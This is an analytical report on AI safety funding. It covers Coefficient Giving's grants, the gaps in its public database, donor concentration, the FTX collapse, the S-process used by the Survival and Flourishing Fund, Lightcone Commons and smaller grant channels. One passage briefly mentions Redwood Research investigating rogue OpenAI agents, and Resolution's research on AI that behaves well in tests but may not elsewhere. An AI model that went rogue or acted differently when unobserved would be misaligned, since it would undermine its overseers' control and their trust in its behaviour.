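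Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, having committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Yet in March, Berger had warned that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time on new organisations that would absorb money later.

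### Why the public database gives other totals

Manifund calculated its $409 million total for 2025 by adding $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from a smaller fund for global catastrophic risks, both listed in Coefficient's public database. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is based on types of work, which don't match the boundaries between funds.

The database is also incomplete. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, staff usually publish an entry within a few months of making a grant, but sometimes wait for the grantee to announce it first. They group some similar grants, and in rare cases they leave one out because publicity could endanger the grantee or make its work much less effective. Grouping may explain why the database lists 189 grants for the whole AI fund in 2025, although Berger's letter reports more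 than 200 for technical safety alone.

Delays in listing grants matter most when giving is growing fast. The autumn edition of Manifund's bulletin found only 88 grants for 2026 in the two funds, worth about $287 million, which is less than Coefficient committed in August. Anyone relying on the database would have concluded that Coefficient's AI giving had fallen that year, when it was on course to roughly triple. Old entries also change; in two weeks of September, for instance, the smaller fund's total for 2025 dropped by $12 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

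### What the largest grants buy

Resolution is a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at UK AISI. It looks for principled reasons to expect an AI system that behaves well in tests to also behave well in situations nobody can easily control. It set out to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

Coefficient gave Resolution more than it was looking for. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base and the rest depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The money pays for researchers, at salaries well above those of nonprofits and universities, and for large amounts of AI model use, because Resolution wants models to do much of the research. A large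 organisation can also spread the cost of good security over many projects, which matters because developers may refuse to share their newest models with an outside group whose security is weak.

The first researchers on Irving's team, though, came from UK AISI and Timaeus, where they were already working on alignment. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could found other groups. The grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what these people achieve together with far more computing power and what they would have achieved in their previous jobs.

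Redwood Research received about $36.6 million in November 2025, before the recommendation of more than $70 million over two years. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that safety infrastructure of this kind clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff. Steady funding allowed Redwood to help investigate the Hugging Face hack, which nobody could have applied for a grant to study in advance. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

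Coefficient has renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, which it describes as more than double what it gave over the previous four. The earlier support therefore averaged less than $8.5 million a year, and the new annual sum is at least about 2.7 times that average, roughly in line with Epoch's plan to triple its capacity. The money will expand Epoch's data collection and model testing and add research on the economics of AI.

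### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its growth. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, so $1 billion is about $23 million per person. While recruiting in May 2026, the foundation told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It expected most of that money to go unspent for another year if it hired one fewer person. Some candidates can earn millions a year doing safety work at AI companies, and Coefficient does not intend to match that pay.

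Sceptics asked why a staff shortage should hold up grants to well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient's staff replied that some of these organisations want a larger share of their money to come from other donors. Others could do useful work with extra funds, but not useful enough to meet the foundation's standard for a grant. Some had only recently found a use for more money, and some were waiting for review. Extra grantmakers would shorten the queue and notice new needs sooner, but they wouldn't help in the first two cases. Hiring is also limited because junior staff need experienced managers. In mid-October the foundation's careers page listed no open roles, a month after it had said it was hiring aggressively.

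Starting organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing grants, but Berger argues that it can produce better results later. His example is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some people at Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS is one of the foundation's best results, chosen in hindsight, so it shows how much an early grant can achieve but is weak evidence of the usual return.

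Coefficient launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for organisations it thinks should exist. It publishes a list of initiatives it wants and offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million for the next, and up to $200 million or more for expansion. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also describes a network of talent scouts, a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder, and pitch days with other organisations. Coefficient's staff think many suitable founders now work at frontier developers.

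A funder that designs projects and then recruits people to run them can easily overrate its own ideas. Berger calls this the "strategic funder" trap, in which grantees become something like subcontractors. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, argues for taking applications from anyone because a good share of its best grants should be for work it would not have known to ask for. Tailwind lets anyone submit an idea for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but the same foundation still decides which ideas get money.

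### Shared blind spots and quiet grantees

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that its size is a problem and that it was slow to see how advances in AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of this work, but it had far too little money to make up for Coefficient's delay. It gave about $15 million to all its projects in 2025, while Coefficient raised its technical safety giving from $46 million to $157 million once it changed its mind.

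Grantees may also hesitate to criticise their funders. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on the foundation's AI governance grants, debated this on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, in *lukeprog’s quick takes*. A commenter there agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own critics, but thought that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz was riskier and could well lose an organisation a grant. He offered this as his best guess and gave no example. Examples would be hard to find, because the people most worried about losing a grant would keep quiet.

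Muehlhauser later posted examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies, though a few of the people listed turned out not to be grantees. The list is good evidence that the foundation's money doesn't stop people from criticising OpenAI or Anthropic. Its larger weakness is that it contains nothing about criticism of the donors themselves.

How much this matters depends on Good Ventures' share of the money. The commenter guessed that it supplied 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team. According to Berger's letter, other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025, or about a fifth. That is well above the 5 per cent implied by the commenter's guess, though he was counting only gifts that would not have happened without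 the foundation's advice. An applicant whom Good Ventures turns down still loses access to most of the money that Coefficient directs.

### Work the main donors leave to others

Good Ventures told the foundation that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said this exclusion was loosely defined and much narrower than critics believed. Good Ventures already paid for work that engaged with Republicans, such as policy fellowships, and his team recommended conservative groups to other donors. He had spent years looking for more such groups and had found few that were good enough. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them.

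He thought there were too few projects, while the foundation's critics thought there was too little money. The two problems are hard to separate, because someone who hears that the largest donor won't pay for conservative advocacy has less reason to start a conservative group, which leaves the foundation with few groups to recommend. Announcing the money that other donors have set aside would help, but only if founders believe it will still be available when their grants come up for renewal.

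Other critics object that safety funders favour research over advocacy. By their count, US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and grantmaking teams have four academically inclined people for every political advocate. They describe perhaps a dozen good policy ideas as "orphaned" because researchers have produced them but nobody is drafting them into bills or pressing legislators to pass them. The critics partly blame informal grantmaking, since a grantmaker who enjoys research can favour it without noticing if no written scoring scheme forces a comparison. In public funding for homelessness services, by contrast, judges award points for stated results, such as the share of clients enrolled in health insurance, and then publish the scores.

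The critique comes from advocates, who would gain if funders accepted it, and we can't tell from a three-to-one ratio whether the next dollar would do more good with an advocate or a researcher. Scoring is also harder in AI safety than in homelessness services. Giving points for meetings with officials or press mentions would reward activity whether or not it made a catastrophe less likely. Still, applicants could learn what the funder values from a published scoring scheme, even if nobody could measure the final result.

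Muehlhauser replies that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, on measures such as export controls for chips and developers' safety policies. He says public argument may be necessary but is a small part of the work. But he also thinks lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risks, which supports much of the critics' case. Behind-the-scenes policy work needs people who can persuade legislators as well as people who write papers.

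### Can outside donors do two to five times better?

In October 2025, the foundation told new donors that it could usually recommend grants it believed were "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The claim rests on four reasons: some good projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope, many grantees need a wider mix of donors, new funders can correct blind spots, and the field as a whole has too little money.

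The last of these can't explain the multiple. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' next dollar also does more good, so the ratio stays the same. Blind spots are a good reason to want independent funders, but they can't explain the multiple either, because a foundation can't recommend grants it has failed to see. That leaves scope and the mix of donors as possible explanations.

Scope could easily produce a ratio of this size. In the logarithmic example with Rosa, Sam and Tess, doubling total spending halved the value of the next dollar. Suppose the same is true of conservative AI policy groups, and that the value of their next dollar would fall to Good Ventures' bar at $50 million of total funding. If they have only $10 million, the next dollar is worth five times as much as one at the bar. At $25 million it is worth twice as much, and at $50 million it is worth the same.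 So the claim can be true for the first new donors but stop being true as more give.

The argument from the mix of donors needs more care. Many grantees want no more than half their money from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else lets them accept another from Good Ventures. The foundation calls this an implicit match. But that second dollar would otherwise have done some good elsewhere. Set the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar at 1 and the value of a dollar to this grantee at v. If each outside dollar brings in m dollars from Good Ventures, its net effect is

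v + m(v − 1).

With a one-to-one match, this comes to 2v − 1. If the grantee is only as good as Good Ventures' next-best option, v and the effect are both 1, and the match adds nothing because matching magnifies an advantage that already exists. For the multiple to reach two, a dollar to the grantee must already be worth 1.5, and for it to reach five, the dollar must be worth 3.

The claim is plausible for a donor who will fund what Good Ventures won't, or who will back a good group that has reached its limit on Good Ventures' money, but it doesn't apply to an outside donation picked at random. The foundation published no calculation behind the range and was looking for donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. The foundation's own spending has since grown very fast, which should have lowered the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar, but other funders have grown too, so the 2025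 range may now be too high or too low.

### The FTX Future Fund

The field briefly had a second donor on this scale. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund. AI safety was one of its main interests. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

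Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX in early November. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned together, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because they expected money that never came.

Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because in an American bankruptcy the estate can sometimes claw back payments made before the collapse, even from recipients who knew nothing of any fraud. The umbrella charity Effective Ventures, whose projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also sought information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. The Alignment Research Center, where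 METR began as a project, chose to return a grant of $1.25 million.

Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered some fast grants. But Open Philanthropy could not easily replace the lost money, because its main donors' wealth had fallen sharply that year along with Facebook's share price. It paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future, including AI safety, while it reconsidered its standard for grants, which it then raised. Organisations that had seemed to have a choice of two large donors now depended more heavily on Open Philanthropy.

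A similar shock could hit several donors at once if their wealth is in the same kind of asset. TNW points out that money for scrutinising frontier AI will increasingly come from shares in the companies that develop it. If those shares fall, the budget for outside investigations may shrink while the systems still need investigating.

### How long a charity lasts when its main donor leaves

Suppose a charity spends $10 million a year. One donor gives $8 million of that, other donors give $2 million, and the charity has $5 million in the bank, enough for six months. When the large donor leaves, it must find $8 million a year from its reserves, which last seven and a half months. In general,

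runway in months = months of spending in reserve ÷ share of income lost.

If the charity had five equal donors and lost one, the same reserves would last 30 months. If it lost its large funder but halved its budget at once, the annual gap would be $3 million and the reserves would last 20 months, not counting redundancy pay and leases. To continue indefinitely on its remaining income, it would have to cut spending by 80 per cent.

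Growth makes this worse. If a big renewal triples the charity's budget to $30 million and its reserves stay at $5 million, they cover only two months' spending. If it then lost 80 per cent of its income, it would run out of money in two and a half months unless it cut spending.

Coefficient usually takes roughly two to four months to investigate and pay an ordinary grant. A charity with seven and a half months could therefore survive if it applied at once to a funder willing to take over the whole sum. Few funders could give that much. Apart from Coefficient, only five in Manifund's table gave at least $8 million to the field in 2025. Replacing Redwood's grant of more than $35 million a year would require more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give in 2026, and part of the Fund's money came from Moskovitz anyway.

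A donor that chooses to stop funding a charity can give it time to adjust. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the animal welfare team often gives a grantee one more year of funding at the same annual level when it decides not to renew, but doesn't guarantee this. Such an exit grant would extend the example charity's runway from seven and a half months to nineteen and a half. A bankrupt donor offers no exit grant, and if its estate might reclaim last year's $8 million, the charity can't safely spend the $5 million it has in the bank.

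Organisations can protect themselves by finding several donors before they need them. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Resolution has started with Coefficient as its only funder and hopes to attract others once it has results. It stays outside the AI companies partly because it may need to warn loudly that alignment is hard. Coefficient's grant makes this possible, but for now Coefficient could also end the work by declining to renew.

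## How several donors and evaluators divide money between applicants

A charity that relies on Coefficient Giving needs the approval of one small group of staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead divides its budget among several evaluators, and each can spend a share on applicants the others would turn down. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has been SFF's main funder since 2019. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs the grant rounds with outside evaluators.

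### From value curves to grants

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do at each grant size. The curve falls as the grant grows. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), everyone can revise their curves as the evaluators debate the applications, and the funder can make some final adjustments to the amounts.

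The software converts these curves into grants by simulating a series of turns. On each turn, an evaluator gives a small sum to the applicant she values most, given what it has already received.

Suppose evaluator 1 has $0.9 million to direct. She values applicant A's first dollar at 10 and B's first dollar at 5, and both values fall in a straight line to 0 at $1 million. Her first $500,000 all goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more to her than B's first. She divides the other $400,000 so that the next dollar stays equally valuable at both. A's curve is twice as steep, so B gets two dollars for each dollar that A gets. If a and b are the two grants in millions, then

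10(1 − a) = 5(1 − b) and a + b = 0.9,

which gives A about $633,000 and B about $267,000. Evaluator 2 has $0.6 million and values only applicant C, so C gets all of it.

The funder's curves determine the two evaluators' budgets in the same way. Suppose he has $1.5 million, and the value he puts on another dollar falls from 10 to 0 over $1.8 million for evaluator 1 and over $1.2 million for evaluator 2. He then gives them $0.9 million and $0.6 million, so that another dollar to either is worth 5 to him. If a debate persuades him to move $300,000 from evaluator 2 to evaluator 1, C loses all $300,000, A gains $100,000 and B gains $200,000.

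The curves continue past the amount the funder is giving, so they can also guide other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses that year's results to recommend grants beyond those Tallinn was funding.

Taking turns gives evaluators some room to act tactically. If evaluator 2 also liked A, she could hide this, let evaluator 1 pay for A and keep her own money for C, which is crowding out on a small scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF four times, thinks this is a minor problem. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) he writes that the method is good enough for people to play honestly, and that it would be obvious if anyone gamed it. But evaluators would notice gaming only if they had time to study one another's curves.

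Applicants also have an incentive to ask for a lot, as long as evaluators believe the request. Suppose B convinces evaluator 1 that it could usefully spend $2 million instead of $1 million. She still values B's first dollar at 5, but B's curve now falls half as fast, so its grant rises from $267,000 to $320,000.

### What one enthusiast can fund

If both evaluators had to approve every grant, A, B and C would get nothing. SFF instead designed the S-process to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about over applicants that everybody likes.

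In 2024, twelve SFF evaluators worked in a Main Track and two smaller tracks concerned with freedom and fairness. Of the 80 organisations in SFF's published list, 54 received money from only one track. Just three (FAR.AI, the Tarbell Fellowship and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) received money from all three tracks, and their grants made up about a tenth of the $19 million total. The evaluators in a track may have given an applicant nothing because they preferred others, not because they disliked it. But if SFF had required agreement between the tracks, it would have made very different grants.

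As a rough illustration, suppose twelve evaluators judge independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of backing a good but unusual project and a 5 per cent chance of backing a bad one. If one backer is enough, the good project gets money 93 per cent of the time and the bad one 46 per cent. If two are needed, the figures fall to 73 and 12 per cent. Requiring a second backer would therefore prevent about three quarters of the bad grants and lose about a fifth of the good ones. Real evaluators talk to each other, so the gap between the two rules is probably smaller.

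The S-process also limits how much money an evaluator can waste on an applicant she wrongly favours. She can't spend more than her share, and whatever she gives that applicant leaves less for her other favourites. This does little against the unilateralist's curse, however, because a small grant may be enough for a dangerous project to go ahead.

Evaluators can't veto a grant, but they can publicly disendorse it, and SFF then prints an asterisk beside the recipient's name. Only the Charter Cities Institute has asterisks in the 2024 list. It has two, but was still due to receive $119,000, all from the Freedom Track.

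SFF also gives some weight to the group's average opinion through a simulated evaluator, which it calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Its curves are the equally weighted average of everyone's. In 2024 the simulated evaluator directed $1.69 million. Three organisations, including The Future Society with $97,000, got all their money from it, apparently because several people rated them reasonably well but nobody made them a top choice.

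Averaging is much less harsh than requiring agreement on an applicant that only one evaluator values. Suppose evaluator 2's curve for C has the same shape as evaluator 1's curve for A. A synthetic evaluator with the whole $1.5 million would then give A and C $625,000 each and B $250,000, almost the same as before. Evaluator 1 sees no value in C, but her zero only halves its score, so C still does well. Unlike taking turns, averaging gives more influence to an evaluator who writes bigger numbers for every applicant, unless the software first puts everyone on a common scale.

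### Speculation Grants

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is too long for an applicant who is about to run out of money. SFF therefore also offers faster grants, which about 40 "speculators" can approve on their own judgement. Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects the speculators, and each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Together they have about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started. Most recipients get their money within a month of approval.

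Applicants also normally need a Speculation Grant to enter the main round. An evaluator can add an applicant who doesn't have one, but over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Many of the 2024 grants were for only $10,000 or $20,000, so they may have mattered to recipients mainly as a way into the main round. Evaluators don't have to read the weakest applications, but a project no speculator likes will rarely reach the people with the most money.

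SFF subtracts a Speculation Grant, which is decided quickly, from whatever the slower round later recommends. If the Speculation Grant was larger, the recipient keeps the difference. In 2024, speculators had paid $4.84 million to organisations on the final list, and $0.85 million of this, or 18 per cent, was more than the evaluators later recommended. Two recipients account for about three quarters of the excess. The round recommended $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that had already received $480,000, and $53,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had already received $260,000.

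The 18 per cent measures disagreement, not error, because the speculators may have been right and the evaluators wrong. The $0.85 million also matches the combined excess of seven organisations on the list, so it seems to leave out anyone who received a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation. If so, the figure understates how often the two groups disagreed.

### SFF's 2026 round

Evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s 2026 Main Round received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. SFF announced recommendations worth $64.58 million on 30 September. It soon cut the total to $63.13 million, for 115 grants, and warned that some details might still change. The estimates in this table come from SFF's call for applications and the results from Manifund.

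| Track | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10M–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | – | $10.40M |
| Total | 12 | $14M–28M | $63.13M |

The three Freedom Track evaluators directed almost half the money, an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track evaluator. Evaluators in every track could consider every eligible application, so the split mainly reflects whose judgement the funders chose to trust, not how much money went to projects about freedom. It also means the round relied on fewer opinions than a panel of twelve suggests.

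The total was more than twice the upper end of SFF's estimate, and the S-process handles such a surprise less well than it seems to. If evaluator 1's budget in the earlier example doubled to $1.8 million, the value of her next dollar would fall from 3.7 to 0.7. Grant sizes would then depend on the far ends of her curves, which an evaluator who expects a much smaller budget has little reason to draw carefully.

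Tallinn is funding $34.10 million of the recommendations and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million. This is a large change from 2024 and 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder. Manifund calls this the first Survival and Flourishing Fund round with more than one funder, but that is probably wrong, because an earlier announcement by the fund also describes "Funders" entering their own numbers.

Moskovitz's arrival makes crowding out harder to avoid. An evaluator who supports one of Coefficient Giving's grantees may now be spending Moskovitz's money on work he would have funded anyway. His arrival also complicates SFF's matching pledges, which aim to make grantees less dependent on a few funders, because a grantee that meets its match with a Coefficient grant receives Moskovitz's money from both sources.

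#### Complaints from the evaluators

While the round was running, one of the Main Track evaluators published a critique, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFC had said the work would take 30 hours, but it took far more. For one task, evaluators had an hour to score their interest in 150 to 200 applications, about 20 seconds each. The applications were so long that this evaluator probably read none in full, and others often worked from AI summaries. Text sometimes disappeared from the software. A second evaluator from the same round endorsed the whole critique.

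SFC replied that evaluators had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide the closer investigations among themselves. It found four cases in which the software had shortened or undone this evaluator's notes. It also defended the long application form, saying that a shorter one would attract more careless applications, which would compete with serious ones for attention.

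Some of the pressure on evaluators' time predates 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant.

The most important complaint about the method is that evaluators' curves don't always match their beliefs. One experienced evaluator's curves initially gave no value to money beyond the first $1.7 million for any applicant. The evaluator raised that limit for some applicants after a colleague objected. Such mistakes can go unnoticed because the software calculates grants just as precisely from careless curves as from careful ones. According to the critique, several evaluators probably also left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults, and many gave too little thought to how soon an applicant would run out of money or whether Good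 Ventures would step in.

Even so, according to the critique, the final decisions are "moderately good" and, at a guess, achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. The critique also describes SFF as clearly better than nothing, unless SFF is discouraging someone from building a better version.

#### The advisory panel and a withdrawn recommendation

SFC also tried to restrict which grants it would handle, partly to avoid funding a large share of advocacy projects. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also declined to facilitate some applications that evaluators wanted to fund, so in 2026 one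 evaluator's enthusiasm was no longer always enough to get an application funded.

During the dispute, SFC invited nine outside organisations to join an advisory panel and asked them for a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC says the panel has no decision-making power, and that SFC's earlier messages wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. Only four members are publicly known: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All of these except the Center for Human-Compatible AI appear in SFF's 2024 list of recommended grants, so some panel members may have been judging organisations that compete with them for money.

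On 3 October, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation to fund John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. It said that after the results came out it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Applicants can therefore lose a recommendation even after SFF has published it, and they would be unwise to hire anyone before the money arrives.

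### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka launched a rival version of the S-process that is open to many more donors. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, and helped develop SFF's software. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders can rank projects themselves, follow the platform's evaluators or bring their own evaluators. They can see the applications and most of the evaluations before committing money.

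When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $9 million and would give a laboratory up to $100,000, while another has $6 million and would give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $60,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller pays the other $40,000 plus the remaining $50,000.

This rule settles how much each funder should pay, which Rosa, Sam and Tess could not agree on, but it doesn't make anyone admit to wanting a project. If the first funder leaves the laboratory off her list, the second pays the full $150,000 and the first has $60,000 to spend elsewhere. Openness is the main protection against this. By default, every funder and evaluator can see the evaluators' rankings. When one funder changes an allocation, the others may respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved the result. A funder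 who then fails to pay within two months can never take part again.

Tallinn offered the first round $10 million on the condition that other funders supplied another $10 million, much like an assurance contract. Pledges at launch totalled about $24 million, including around $5 million from Moskovitz. By 1 November the platform expected to distribute about $45 million, and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, had announced a grant of $275,000. Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has decided the round's grants, and has published a report on them.

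Funders pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants, with 3 per cent going to the platform and 2 per cent to the evaluators whose advice they follow. The largest funders get discounts. At the full rate, $45 million in grants would bring in $2.25 million in fees, of which evaluators would get $900,000, or $60,000 each if all fifteen had equal influence. Evaluators are therefore paid for persuading funders to trust them, whether or not the grants they recommend turn out well. They earn nothing by advising a funder to keep the money for a better opportunity next year.

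Lightcone Commons drops several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, and evaluators can skip meetings and ignore applications outside their field. Nobody can block a grant that another funder wants to make, although Lightcone may refuse to process the payment through its own nonprofit or company. Without a veto, the platform is exposed to the unilateralist's curse, but it encourages evaluators to share their objections before anyone decides, one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest.

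Several people have more than one role. Habryka runs the platform and is also an evaluator. Nate Soares, another evaluator, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A third, Caleb Parikh, manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which put about $2 million into the first round. SFF's 2024 list includes grants to all three of their organisations. As at Coefficient Giving, a strict ban on such ties would leave few people able to judge applicants.

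For urgent cases, Lightcone Commons has "direct grantors" with budgets that they can spend immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of that allocation goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor who chooses projects that the round later backs can therefore use the same money again and again. If a fraction h of the spending comes back each time, an initial budget B eventually pays for

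B + hB + h²B + … = B / (1 − h)

in grants. A budget of $100,000 stretches to $250,000 if 60 per cent comes back each time, and to $1 million if 90 per cent does. The scheme rewards grantors for predicting what other evaluators will like, so it may draw them away from the unusual projects that a lone grantor is best placed to support.

The first round accepted applications until 23 August, and Habryka promised recommendations about two months later. He planned at first to hold a round every three months, but the platform now aims for one a month. He hopes this will reduce the average wait to two or three weeks. But monthly rounds will give evaluators less time for the debates meant to expose careless or tactical rankings.

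### Pooled funds and regranting

Habryka recommends that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend ten hours comparing evaluators. That isn't sensible for a donor with $500. Pooled funds suit small donors better, because one team chooses grants for everybody who contributes. The Long-Term Future Fund did this for AI safety and related causes from 2017. It made more than 820 grants, many of them to individuals, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average.

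A pooled fund has to promise grants while its donations are uncertain. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, once reported that the managers had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that met their standard, because they did not know how much money would come in. An S-process round handles this better because evaluators rank many more projects than they expect to fund, and the software adjusts the grants to whatever sum arrives.

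The fund closed in August 2026 partly because of money, but its outgoing managers also blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, to companies and for policy-related work. Several of them planned to keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and two part-time advisers. It typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and aims to answer within six to eight weeks, although it warns on its form that answers may take longer. It had published no grants by the start of November. Lundin is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and so may assess both applications from someone who applies to both.

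The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors, but it works more like one trusted person with a budget. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It reports raising over $30 million and making more than 150 grants. It has no open application form or formal way to donate. Its grants through Manifund averaged $99,000 in the first ten months of 2026. These are a small part of its giving, so outsiders can't say much about its choices as a whole.

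Regranting explicitly relies on one person's judgement. Manifund gives regrantors budgets to spend as they see fit, and donors can back a regrantor or fund a project directly. Proposals and grants are public, and a decision can take only days. For example, the Falcon Fund, led by regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, mostly offers grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. By November 2026, Manifund had helped about 167 projects raise $7.05 million that year, an average of roughly $42,000 each.

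BlueDot Impact's rapid grants are much smaller. In the 17 days after 15 October it added 104 of them, about six a day, worth an average of $4,500. BlueDot takes longer over bigger requests, usually deciding within 12 days on career transition grants of up to $200,000 and within about four weeks on seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new organisations. It also introduces seed applicants to larger funders such as Coefficient Giving, so a quick first grant can support an organisation while a larger funder makes a slower and more careful decision.

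The website grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, received 581 applications for $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi. It funded 33 of them, or 5.7 per cent, with an average grant of $30,303. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications. If all the winners came from that group, 58 endorsed projects were not funded, and funding them at the same average would have cost another $1.8 million.

### Speed, cost and error

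The table compares these channels in 2026, using figures from Manifund, Habryka and SFF. Lightcone's time is for its first round.

| Channel | Who decides | Time to a decision | Typical or average grant | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF Main Round | 2 funders, advised by 12 evaluators | Just over 5 months | $549,000 | All recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders, advised by 15 evaluators | About 2 months | – | Round report |
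| Transformative AI Fund | One small team | 6–8 weeks or more | $10,000–150,000 | None by November |
| AISTOF | Mainly one person | No open applications | $99,000 through Manifund | Partial |
| Manifund | Each donor or regrantor | As little as a few days | $42,000 | Proposals and grants |
| BlueDot rapid grants | BlueDot staff | About 5 days | $3,000 | Totals and a partial list |
| grantmaking.ai | Reviewers | – | $30,303 | Results and a retrospective |

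It makes sense to spend longer reviewing larger grants. Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour. Four hours on an application would cost $400, which is 13 per cent of a $3,000 grant but less than 0.1 per cent of a $549,000 one. BlueDot can therefore decide quickly and accept more mistakes. SFF has less excuse for reviewing proposals quickly. If all twelve evaluators had kept to 30 hours, they would have spent 360 hours on about 200 proposals, or less than two hours on each. They would have directed around $175,000 for every hour worked. They actually worked longer, but even if they had worked three times as long, an extra week of their time would have cost little compared with the grants they directed.

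SFF's five months are therefore mostly waiting, which hurts applicants more than SFF. Researchers may take other jobs in the meantime, and plans go out of date. Speculation Grants help in the most urgent cases. More frequent rounds would help everyone else, and SFF already has the software to run them. But it would need evaluators willing to work several times a year, and an evaluator who was already unhappy with a single annual round might not return.

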